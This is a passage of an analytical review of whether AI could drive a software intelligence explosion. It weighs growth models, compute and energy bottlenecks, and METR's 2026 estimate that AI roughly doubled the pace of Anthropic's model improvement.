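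A short run of data isn't enough to tell which kind of growth is under way. Suppose capability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If that pattern continued, capability would be about 310 times its starting level after a year but would never become infinite, even though the first few months resemble a curve that does. Weak returns now don't rule out an explosion either, because strong returns later could make up for them. An elasticity above 1 is therefore only limited evidence for an explosion. Ord recommends also measuring generation times, and suggests that governments might require leading developers to report them.

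### Why the choice of measure matters

Whether growth looks faster than exponential also depends on the scale used to measure it, as with chess ratings. But switching to a logarithmic scale can't change whether the curve reaches infinity by a given date, because the logarithm of a number grows without limit whenever the number does.

Other measures don't rise together like this. Suppose an AI improves from one mistake in 100 hours of work to one in 1,000 hours and then one in 10,000. Its average time between mistakes has grown a hundredfold, but its chance of finishing an hour's work without a mistake has risen only from about 99% to 99.99%. If the time between mistakes became infinite, the success rate at that kind of work would reach 100%, but the AI might still be bad at other kinds, and another system might do much harder tasks.

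Economists often use efficiency for A so that they can count units of compute instead of measuring intelligence. Ord observes that this models a "labour explosion", in which the number of copies of an AI researcher keeps growing but the copies don't become more intelligent. He thinks the model may give a lower bound on what could happen, because AI could also work on raising its own intelligence whenever that helped more. But more copies might not help much with work that nobody can check, and even unlimited compute might not teach current systems to do well in fields with no clear way to score an answer.

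The threshold that Cunningham and colleagues calculate avoids part of this problem, because changing the scale of the capability index doesn't affect the result. If the index had ten times as many points, a 1% rise in efficiency would add ten times as many of them, but each point would add a tenth as much research effort. The result still depends on which abilities the index measures. A model could gain several points by getting better at mathematics and coding tests without getting better at choosing experiments, and those points would add less research effort than the average point does.

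## Whether computing hardware and energy would hold progress back

Most of those calculations count researchers but leave out the chips they need for experiments. A company with a million automated researchers would still have to test their ideas, which in AI usually means training models.

### Why better ideas still need experiments

A new rule for choosing practice problems, for example, would have to do well in small training runs and then in larger ones. A cleverer researcher would propose better rules and drop bad ones sooner, but would still need some of these runs.

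Research labour could become abundant long before experiments do. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of words, per day. Models have used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours, so those chips could do the work of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. This assumes that an expert-level AI would need no more computing power than current models. But a chip running an automated researcher can't run an experiment at the same time. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown a hundredfold in six months.

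Economists call two inputs substitutes if more of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and complements if each is of little use without the other. Gas and electric heaters are substitutes, while taxis and taxi drivers are complements. If research labour and compute are complements, most of those 20 million researchers could do little until they had more chips.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses a standard economic formula to show how much this matters:

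Pace of progress = (½ × K^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

K is compute and L is research labour, each as a multiple of its current amount. The number ρ is 1 if compute and labour are perfect substitutes and below 0 if they are complements. Suppose a company gets ten times as many researchers, all as good as its current ones, but no more compute. If ρ is −1, the pace is 1 / (½ + ½ × 1/10), or about 1.8 times the current one. The table gives the pace for other values of ρ, ignoring duplicated work and the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

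| How labour and compute combine | 10 times the researchers | 1,000 times | Unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes (ρ = 0.61) | 4.6 | 330 | No limit |
| In between (ρ = 0) | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |
| Weak complements (ρ = −0.2) | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| Moderate complements (ρ = −0.4) | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| Strong complements (ρ = −1) | 1.8 | 2 | 2 |
| Perfect complements | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The middle rows hardly differ with ten times as many researchers. The disagreement is about thousands or millions of times as many, where complements limit progress no matter how many researchers are added.

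Progress would not stay at the ceiling either, because ideas would keep getting harder to find. Epoch AI argued, in a post that Forethought quotes, that the value of ρ found in American manufacturing, about −0.4, would end a software explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold. Forethought could not tell where the tenfold figure came from, but Jones's equation gives something similar. If λ and β are both 1, and research has reached the ceiling of 5.7, software progress falls back to today's rate once software is 5.7 times as efficient. If β is 0.5, that takes a 32-fold improvement. So even moderate complements would allow a burst of progress, and its size depends heavily on how fast ideas get harder to find.

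### Two answers from the same data

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how well labour and compute substitute for each other in AI research. They collected figures on staff, wages, compute and chip prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. The data run from 2014 to 2024 and contain 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

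Wages at these companies rose over the period while the price of compute fell. A company that can easily replace labour with compute should respond by buying much more compute per employee. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is the percentage by which compute per employee rises when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute. Labour and compute are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

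Whitfill and Wu's simplest calculation gave a σ of 2.58, which matches the top row of the table. They then considered that researchers may need experiments close in size to the largest current models more than they need raw compute, and that each such experiment takes more compute as those models grow. With this change, σ was −0.10. A negative value makes no economic sense, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean perfect complements, as in the bottom row.

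The answers differ because the price of a calculation fell relative to wages, while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. The companies spent a growing share of their money on compute. If compute was getting cheaper, they seem to have been substituting it for labor, but if it was getting more expensive, the growing share suggests that they couldn't do without it.

The data are too weak to decide between the two. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024, that it was always a third of training compute. Using the wrong fraction would not matter if the true fraction never changed. But a constant fraction also means that each company could always run the same number of near-frontier experiments, so the data can't show what happens when that number changes. Whitfill and Wu admit that their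 second estimate could be badly wrong for this reason.

The first estimate is also uncertain. When they calculated the price of compute another way, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the result as similar, but the two values are on opposite sides of the threshold in their model.

If σ is below 1, Whitfill and Wu's model produces an explosion only if people working without AI would also have produced one, which they find fairly implausible. Chan and colleagues conclude that a software explosion is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, and that nobody yet knows whether they must.

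### How much past progress depended on scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that the fraction of compute a better algorithm saves often depends on the size of the training run. Estimates of algorithmic efficiency usually assume that the fraction is the same for small and large runs.

The researchers began with an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made language-model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find where the gain came from, they took a small modern model, reversed one improvement at a time, and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same score. Most improvements made training less than twice as efficient. The separate gains multiplied to 21.7 times, but because the improvements overlapped, the combined gain was only 7.9 times. Even after the researchers added published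 estimates for improvements they had not tested, the total gain at small scale stayed below 100 times.

Much of the missing gain seems to have come from scale. The transformer, introduced in 2017 and now used in nearly all language models, replaced an older type of network called the LSTM. In small experiments, an LSTM needed about eight times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest score and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Gundlach and colleagues extended this trend to the largest training runs of 2023 and estimated that an LSTM would need 352 times as much. A better balance between network size and the amount of training data also saved more compute in larger runs, by a factor of about 3.7 by 2023. All the other improvements they counted added a factor of 2.6.

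Multiplying the three gives a roughly 3,400-fold improvement, or nearly 12 doublings. More than ten of those came from the two changes whose value grew with scale.

Suppose a developer had adopted the transformer in 2017, invented nothing afterwards and trained ever larger models. Compared with an LSTM of the same size, its models would have seemed to gain algorithmic efficiency every year. A self-improvement loop running on a fixed number of chips would not get this gain. Estimates of r that credit this gain to researchers are therefore probably too high, as Chan and colleagues also warn.

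An algorithm that is excellent in large runs may look mediocre in small ones, so a company short of compute might discard it. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on chips or energy could slow the search for better algorithms as well as their use.

The study's own experiments were small, though, with models of at most 29 million weights, and the figure of 352 depends on extending a trend far beyond that size. The study also stops at 2023, before developers began using reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length. A self-improvement loop with fixed compute could still make progress, because the leading companies already have enough chips to test ideas at a very large scale.

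### Getting more from the same chips

People who expect a software explosion reply that researchers could run smaller experiments, choose them better, and use models that need less compute.

Many useful ideas came from small experiments. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) traced 36 improvements used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 back to the papers that introduced them. Half would have been possible with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, or with eight H100s, a type of Nvidia chip. Nine needed hardly any compute because they were faster ways of doing the same calculations. The original transformer experiments ran on a single machine with eight chips.

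The transformer, the most valuable change in Gundlach's analysis, came from a small experiment. Sceptics have a better example in the changed balance between network size and training data. An influential early study recommended the wrong balance, partly because its models were too small.

Barnett counted only the experiments in the published papers, which leaves out failed attempts, later full-scale tests and anything companies kept secret. Excluding improvements that needed almost no compute, the compute used to develop a new one grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, a typical improvement in 2028 will need around 1,000 H100s, still far fewer than developers used to train the largest models of 2025. A University of Chicago team was less hopeful in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, finding that the largest past advances had needed a lot of compute to develop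 and validate. Both findings can be right if small experiments are often enough to come up with an idea but not to justify using it in an expensive training run.

Better researchers could also waste fewer experiments, by designing them more carefully and stopping the unpromising ones early. Forethought cites a survey that asked AI researchers to guess how much faster a company would progress if everyone on its staff were as good as its best employee. The median answer was six times as fast. If that is even roughly right, the ceilings of 1 and 2 in the table are much too low. But only eight researchers answered, and nobody has tested their guesses.

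More efficient models are a less certain remedy. If training becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. But it will probably use the same gain to make its largest model better. If its chips can run 100 experiments, each 1% of the size of its largest training run, they can still run only 100 of that relative size after efficiency doubles.

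Forethought has a good reply to the objection that too little compute for near-frontier experiments would hold progress back. The largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of compute for about ten years, so the world can now run fewer near-frontier experiments. If these experiments were a strict limit, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and it doesn't seem to have. This is strong evidence that compute and research labour are not perfect complements. It is weaker evidence against moderate complementarity, because the number of researchers was growing quickly at the same time and may have hidden the effect of running fewer experiments.

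*METR Time Horizons* describes a more recent case from 2024 and 2025, when the length of the tasks that AI models could complete began to grow faster but growth in compute spending did not speed up. The post attributes this to reinforcement learning and infers that progress depends less on compute than people had thought. One new method can have this effect, but recursive self-improvement would need a steady supply of new methods, and the post expected a slowdown in 2026 and 2027.

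AI companies act as if compute is scarce. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) calls it a "gating factor" that may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August 2026, but OpenAI's supply of compute had also grown, so coding agents can't be the only cause. That month OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and within a week chip use for training experiments on Astra-class models fell by 59%. Researchers evidently had plenty of other experiments waiting, because they quickly moved enough work onto the freed chips to offset about 85% of the drop.

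Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which both inputs matter and neither sets a ceiling:

Pace of progress = labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

In this model, ten times the labour with the same compute makes progress about 3.5 times as fast, and ten times as much of both makes it ten times as fast. A company dividing a fixed number of chips between running automated researchers and running their experiments would do best to give 55% to the researchers. The evaluation organisation METR found that faster growth in training compute does not explain Anthropic's recent acceleration, as Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. But Tadepalli argues that growth in research compute, as distinct from training compute, explains much of it.

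Forethought's best guess is that ρ is between −0.2 and 0. In that range, limited compute would hardly slow an explosion at first but might well do so after a few tenfold increases in research labour. Forethought puts the chance that software alone could raise effective training compute 100,000-fold in less than a year at 10–40%. These estimates seem reasonable given the thin evidence, although the difference between −0.2 and 0 matters earlier than Forethought suggests. With 1,000 times as many researchers, progress would already be three times as fast if ρ were 0 as it would be if ρ were −0.2.

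### Chip supply in 2026

A self-improvement loop could overcome the shortage of experiments if AI also helped produce more chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total computing power of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. AI already contributes to this growth indirectly, because better models bring in more revenue, which helps pay for more chips.

However much AI companies spend, they can't buy more chips than factories can make. In 2026 the clearest shortage was in memory, which an AI chip needs in large amounts to hold a model's weights. Android Authority reported in December 2026 that, according to the market research company IDC, supply agreements and locked-in AI orders were taking about half of the available memory capacity. AI companies have outbid phone and computer makers for memory, but once they have most of the supply, further growth has to come from new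 factories.

*No Permits, No Fabs*, a 2021 report by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found that chip factories built in the United States during the 2010s took about two and a half years from the start of construction to production. Engineers then need more time to raise the share of chips that work, and each advanced chip takes months to make. AI can speed up design, and Chan and colleagues note that it already helps lay out chips. They also suggest that robots might one day automate chip production. Until then, equipment and construction will still delay the production of better designs.

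China provides a partial test of how losing chips affects AI developers. Chinese developers had been renting advanced chips abroad. Since 19 November 2026, the United States has required licences for such chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. *The Business Times* reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely.

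This is a forecast from a company with an interest in the outcome, not an observed effect. Still, it suggests that losing chips would slow Moonshot down without stopping it. In Tadepalli's model, a company's progress halves if it loses 79% of its research compute and keeps all its staff. The real relationship would be more complicated, because Moonshot also needs chips to train and run its models.

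### Power supply

New chips also need electricity. In *Energy and AI* (2025), the International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity, and projected about 945 terawatt-hours for 2030. The world can generate that much, but getting enough power to one site is difficult because data centres cluster together and a new one may need as much electricity as a city.

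The agency found that a new transmission line takes four to eight years to build in advanced economies and that waiting times for transformers and cables had doubled in three years. It estimated that about a fifth of planned data-centre projects could face delays.

The largest training runs make this harder. *Scaling Intelligence*, a 2025 report by Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute, found that the power demand of these runs was more than doubling every year, and projected that the largest would draw 4 to 16 gigawatts by 2030. A large nuclear reactor produces about one gigawatt. Developers can avoid some of the wait by installing gas turbines beside the data centre or by spreading a training run over several sites. Both options cost more, and turbines also have waiting lists.

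A shortage of new power would slow the growth of compute, though existing data centres would keep running. In Tadepalli's model, which gives a rough idea of the effect, research compute growing 3.3-fold a year speeds up progress by about 71% a year. If power shortages cut this growth to 1.5-fold, the speedup falls to 20%. To make up the difference, a company would need research labour to grow about 1.9 times as fast as before. That would be very hard with human staff but might be feasible with automated researchers, provided the company had chips to run them on.

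### What the brain's energy use shows

People who expect rapid gains often point out that the human brain learns with very little energy. It runs on about 20 watts, so over 20 years it uses roughly 3.5 megawatt-hours, which is about as much electricity as an average American home uses in four months.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) lists the chip time that developers published for training two 2024 models. DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, and the largest version of Llama 3.1 took 30.84 million on H100s. At about 700 watts per chip, DeepSeek-V3 used about 2,000 megawatt-hours and Llama 3.1 about 21,600, before counting cooling and other equipment. That is as much energy as about 560 human brains use in 20 years for DeepSeek-V3, and about 6,200 for Llama 3.1. A training run that drew one gigawatt for three months would use as much as about 600,000 brains do in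 20 years.

This gap comes partly from hardware and partly from the amount of calculation. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith judged that 10^15 operations per second was probably enough to match the brain. At that rate, a brain performs about 6 × 10^23 operations in 20 years. Meta used about 4 × 10^25 to train Llama 3.1, or 60 times as many, and each operation took about 100 times as much energy as one in the brain. A self-improvement loop driven by software alone could reduce only the number of operations.

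Carlsmith's figure is very uncertain, however. If the brain performs a hundred times fewer operations than that, the whole gap comes from the amount of calculation, and better software might close it. If the brain performs a hundred times more, the whole gap comes from the hardware.

The comparison also favors the brain by leaving out the energy used in evolution, which supplied the brain's basic design. If 10,000 of our ancestors were alive at any time over the last six million years, each with a 10-watt brain, those brains used about 5,000 terawatt-hours in total, more than 200,000 times as much as the Llama run. This figure greatly overstates the energy that went into the design, since the brains were mostly keeping their owners alive. The human genome also holds less than a gigabyte of information, far too little to specify trillions of connections between neurons, so evolution provided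 something more like a training recipe than a trained network.

A fair comparison would also count the energy AI developers use to work out how to train a model. If final training runs take about 10% of research compute, as in an estimate for OpenAI that Cunningham and colleagues cite, developing a model takes about ten times as much energy as its final run.

Copying favours the machine because a developer can run a million copies of a model after training it once, while 20 years of human learning produce one educated person. The energy used in the Llama run, divided among a million copies, comes to about 22 kilowatt-hours each, less than 1% of what a brain uses in 20 years. The copies also need power to run. A server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts, as much as 500 brains. If it handled 100 conversations at once, each would use as much power as five brains.

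The human brain reaches adult ability on a few megawatt-hours, which is good evidence that energy doesn't prevent a machine from learning much more efficiently than current models do. But nobody knows how to build a machine that learns as the brain does, or how much of the brain's design would work on existing chips, so the comparison doesn't show how quickly AI researchers could achieve that efficiency.

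### Physical limits

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing information takes a minimum amount of energy, about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules per bit at room temperature. An H100 chip performs about 10^15 operations per second at 700 watts, so each operation uses about 7 × 10^−13 joules. If each operation erases 1,000 bits, the chip uses about 240,000 times the minimum. Computers that avoided erasing information could in principle use less energy than Landauer's minimum, though nobody has built a practical one.

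Silicon chips will run into other limits long before that. Transistors leak energy even when they are switched off, and moving data along wires also takes energy. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimated that the standard type of silicon chip could become about 200 times as energy efficient as it was then. If efficiency doubled every two years, this would take about 15 years. AI might shorten the design work, but factories would still have to produce each generation of chips.

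Today's kind of chip has room for a 200-fold gain in efficiency, so physics will not limit AI progress in the next few years. But efficiency can't keep doubling for many decades without a new kind of chip.

### Which limits could stop a software loop

Of these limits, only a shortage of compute for experiments could stop a loop driven by software alone. This would happen if progress depended on experiments close in size to the largest models, because adding researchers or making algorithms more efficient would not allow more experiments of that size. Many small experiments have succeeded, so a strict limit of this kind is unlikely, but a softer one is quite likely and could end an acceleration after a few years' worth of progress. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) gives estimates consistent with this: about a 60% chance that such an explosion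 would fit more than three years of progress into one year, but only about a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten.

Companies could find out much more about whether computing hardware would hold progress back. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, perhaps using AI agents as the labour to save money. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both.

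A lack of new chip factories and power lines can't stop AI from improving itself on existing hardware. If progress slows because there is too little computing power for experiments, new hardware could speed it up again, but most kinds of construction take years. A software explosion could therefore be over before the first factory planned in response to it opened. Landauer's bound, the theoretical minimum energy for erasing a bit, is too far below what current hardware uses to affect any of this.

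## How much AI was speeding up AI research in 2026

The estimates so far mostly come from past data or from models of what full automation would do. In the autumn of 2026, an outside group, METR, examined a leading company directly. After eleven weeks at Anthropic, METR concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, mainly because of help from AI. Anthropic removed much of the supporting evidence from the published version, and METR said the true figure could be closer to 1.3 times or 3 times.

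### Why the share of code says little about speed

Until then, most of the public evidence consisted of figures Anthropic had chosen to release. According to Tom's Hardware, the company said its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code as in 2021–2025. According to a securities filing that Infobae described in October, Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, and each engineer's daily output in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level.

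The share of code that an AI writes is a poor guide to how fast research is moving. Suppose engineers used to write 100 lines a day. If they still write 100 and Claude adds 900, Claude's share is 90%. If Claude writes 90 of the original 100 lines and the engineers write ten, its share is also 90%, but the company produces no more code than before.

The amount of code is more informative, though extra lines are usually worth less than the first ones. When code takes almost no effort to write, people ask for programs they would not have spent a day writing themselves. Anthropic called its own eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, since it measures quantity, not quality. Some of the code may also be poor. METR's *Notes* include a finding from March 2026 that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the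 automated tests in SWE-bench.

Writing code is also only part of research, so by Amdahl's law even instant coding would at most double the speed of a researcher who had spent half their time on it. Thomas Kwa of METR nevertheless argued in July that, under standard economic assumptions, eight times as much code implies that coding agents alone had more than doubled individual researchers' productivity. In a formula like Tadepalli's, if code has a weight of one-third in a researcher's output, eight times the code doubles the output, and 45 times the code multiplies it by about 3.6.

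In a more relevant estimate, from September 2026, Anthropic said Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from below 1% in February. The estimate used ratings from Anthropic's own models. If Claude did that 26% without taking any staff time, the staff could get through about 1.35 times as much work in total. Time spent supervising Claude would lower this figure, and Claude's help with the other 74% would raise it.

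The trend in Anthropic's data is more striking than the level. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated the data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. That is a long way to extend a six-month trend, especially one that depends on Anthropic's models rating the work of its own models.

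### What METR measured

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how quickly Anthropic's models were improving. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's method. METR's staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. They did not try out the unreleased models.

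METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It includes models that Anthropic never released, dated by when most Anthropic employees got access. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The real uncertainty is wider than that interval. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the interval covers only errors in each model's score. When METR changed other parts of the analysis, such as the assumption about how difficulty varies across test questions, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of these alternative analyses fitted the data about equally well.

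Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR offered two explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to the tests less than its competitors do. If the first explanation is right, 1.9 is too high.

A single jump in scores could also look like a change in speed. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a new class of model above Opus. Someone looking only at released models could argue that scores jumped once with Mythos and otherwise rose at the usual rate. Mowshowitz points out that the unreleased models make that argument hard to maintain, and that including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. But the LessWrong user dprkay (2026) found in *dprkay's Shortform* that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the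 earlier one also fit the data quite well. On that reading, progress did speed up, but by less than METR's central figure.

Most of METR's team settled on "around twice" after weighing this graph with evidence that isn't public. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, where someone can state the goal clearly and grade the result. METR said the connection to broader ability was uncertain, and the tests are becoming less useful because the newest models already get most of the answers right.

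### How much of the speedup came from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It judged that factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. It guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. If the pace doubled, an 80% share would mean AI alone raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate.

AI may have sped up research by letting people try more ideas. One researcher told METR in an interview that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more. Another thought that hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speedup. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speedup came from AI.

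New training methods can speed up progress even when people, rather than AI, invent them. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* reports strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability measures and links it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The first such models appeared in late 2024, within METR's comparison period, so their arrival can't explain a further speedup a year later, though later improvements in the same kind of training could. Tadepalli argues that growth in research compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration, which is another reason to treat the 80% as a guess.

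According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. It also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own. Researchers at the company described "signs of life", early indications that such contributions might come soon. So in October 2026 AI self-improvement still depended on people, who chose what to try and used AI to try more of it.

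### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose any such removal. METR wrote that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details were confidential and might help its competitors speed up. This is believable, since a rival that learned which changes had helped most would know what to copy.

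The missing evidence includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts, and METR's reasons for crediting most of the current speedup to AI. Outsiders can argue about the graph of scores, as dprkay did, but they have to take METR's word on what caused the acceleration and whether anything is about to stop it, the two points that matter most for recursive self-improvement. A reader who expects a shortage of experiment compute to slow progress, for example, can't see why METR thought otherwise.

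In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though less than twofold. According to Brinsa, a private version of the report included details the public one left out, putting the central estimate just below 2 and adding that the true figure might plausibly be higher. Using the private version, METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one leading indicator. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but called it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

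METR is fairly independent. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that it is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague reviewed that person's work. METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. It isn't obvious whether any of this would raise or lower the estimate. Midway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety.

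### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she argues in three steps that if AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more.

The first calculation assumes that capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, and that only the methods began to improve faster. If each used to supply half of the progress, the contribution from methods has to triple for total progress to double, because compute still supplies the same amount. If methods used to supply two-thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra considers 2.5 to 3 reasonable, then widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

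The second step assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally for finding better methods, and that experiment compute did not start growing faster. Under these assumptions, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so a company needs four to nine times the labour to find improvements two to three times as fast.

The third step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Before AI helped much, growth in staff and compute offset the rising difficulty and kept progress steady. At twice the pace, researchers use up the easy ideas twice as fast, while the human staff grows about as fast as before. AI's help therefore has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra thinks that after several months the speedup in labour may need to be about tenfold, though she says it could be substantially more or less.

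By tenfold she means that researchers would do everything ten times as fast. Having ten times as many researchers would achieve less, because they would duplicate some of each other's work. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls this "serial labor acceleration". A company has a fourfold acceleration if it would be equally happy keeping its AI tools or losing them and having its staff do everything four times as fast. In April 2026, Redwood Research thought Anthropic was very unlikely to have reached even fourfold.

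Cotra's result depends heavily on how much of the overall speedup is real and due to AI. The table applies her first two steps to other values for that amount, assuming that methods previously accounted for between half and two-thirds of progress.

| Overall speedup from AI | Speedup in finding better methods | Labour needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.45–1.6 times | 2.1–2.6 times |
| 1.8 times | 2.2–2.6 times | 4.8–6.8 times |
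| 2 times | 2.5–3 times | 6.3–9 times |
| 3 times | 4–5 times | 16–25 times |

The 1.8 row follows from METR's central estimate if AI caused 80% of the acceleration, and the third step could bring its figures close to ten. The 1.3 row roughly follows from the all-developer estimate of 1.4 with the same 80%, in which case slightly more than a twofold gain in labour would be enough. The labour figures also depend on the assumption about experiments, and all of them would halve if the company had twice as much experiment compute as the old trend would have given it.

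Cotra notes that her tenfold figure agrees surprisingly well with what Anthropic's staff report, but the match is mildly reassuring at best. In informal Slack polls, answered with emoji, staff said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions, and noted that people find it hard to answer such surveys accurately. An employee who finishes a day's programming in 40 minutes may also leave the days spent waiting for a training run out of their estimate.

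### Whether the loop could sustain itself

Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Six weeks earlier, Naam had argued that the self-improvement loop would need to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He expects AI to improve very fast compared with almost any other technology, but without a sudden explosion.

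Cotra and Naam disagree less than they seem to, because they estimate different quantities. Cotra's tenfold figure describes how much AI helps researchers now. Naam's figure compares how much additional help each further improvement brings with how much it would have to bring for progress to keep its speed without more people or chips. An AI can double the pace of research even if keeping up that pace still depends mostly on growth in staff and compute.

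We can put both estimates on the scale that Cunningham and colleagues use, where a loop sustains itself if its strength is above 1. Naam's estimate corresponds to a strength of 0.1 to 0.2. Under Cotra's square-root rule, ten times the labour with the same compute gives about 3.2 times the research effort. According to dprkay, scores on METR's graph have recently been rising by about 29 points a year. If one year's 29 points produced the whole gain in effort, each point added about 4%. Cunningham and colleagues calculated a threshold of 15% per point, so the loop's strength would be a little over a quarter, almost four times too weak to sustain itself.

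This rough calculation assumes that a point on Anthropic's index is worth about the same as one on Epoch AI's. Other estimates of how fast efficiency improves would put the threshold as low as 7%. The calculation also averages the gain across points. If the last eight points had produced the entire gain, each would have added about 15%, right at the threshold. Still, even Cotra's large estimate of the current speedup does not imply that the loop can already sustain itself.

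They also had different evidence, because Naam published on 27 September, before METR's data on unreleased models came out in November. That data seriously weakened his argument that there were no signs of acceleration. His other arguments, that progress gets harder and that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources, don't depend on whether there were such signs. Cotra's third step also relies on progress getting harder.

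In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) separates the loop into three links and asks what METR's findings imply about each. He now sees the link from better AI to more research labour as much stronger, because a moderate rise in capability seems to have brought a large rise in labour.

The link from labour to total research effort also looks stronger. The pace of progress seems to have doubled without faster growth in compute, which should have been impossible if experiments were a strict limit. Under the formula in Forethought's analysis of compute, if labour and compute are strong complements, the pace of research can never exceed twice its old level, but Cotra's first step requires 2.5 to 3 times that level. Compute could still become a bottleneck at ten or a hundred times today's labour, which Davidson always found more plausible than an earlier bottleneck.

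He raised his estimate of the last link, from research effort to better AI, only a little. He says people who doubt AI's role in the speedup should raise that estimate more, since something must have made progress faster. He moved moderately towards expecting an intelligence explosion, but thinks it "still could go either way". He moved much further towards expecting full automation of AI research soon. He thinks this would make progress two to three times as fast, even if progress did not keep accelerating.

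### Agents with open-ended research questions

METR's estimate covers work that someone can grade, and much AI research isn't like that. In the experiment that Salvaggio cites, agents worked on the questions behind unpublished NeurIPS submissions (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*). Because the papers were unpublished, the agents could not have memorised the answers or found them online. The researchers who wrote the papers had spent months on the same questions, so they could judge the agents' work in depth.

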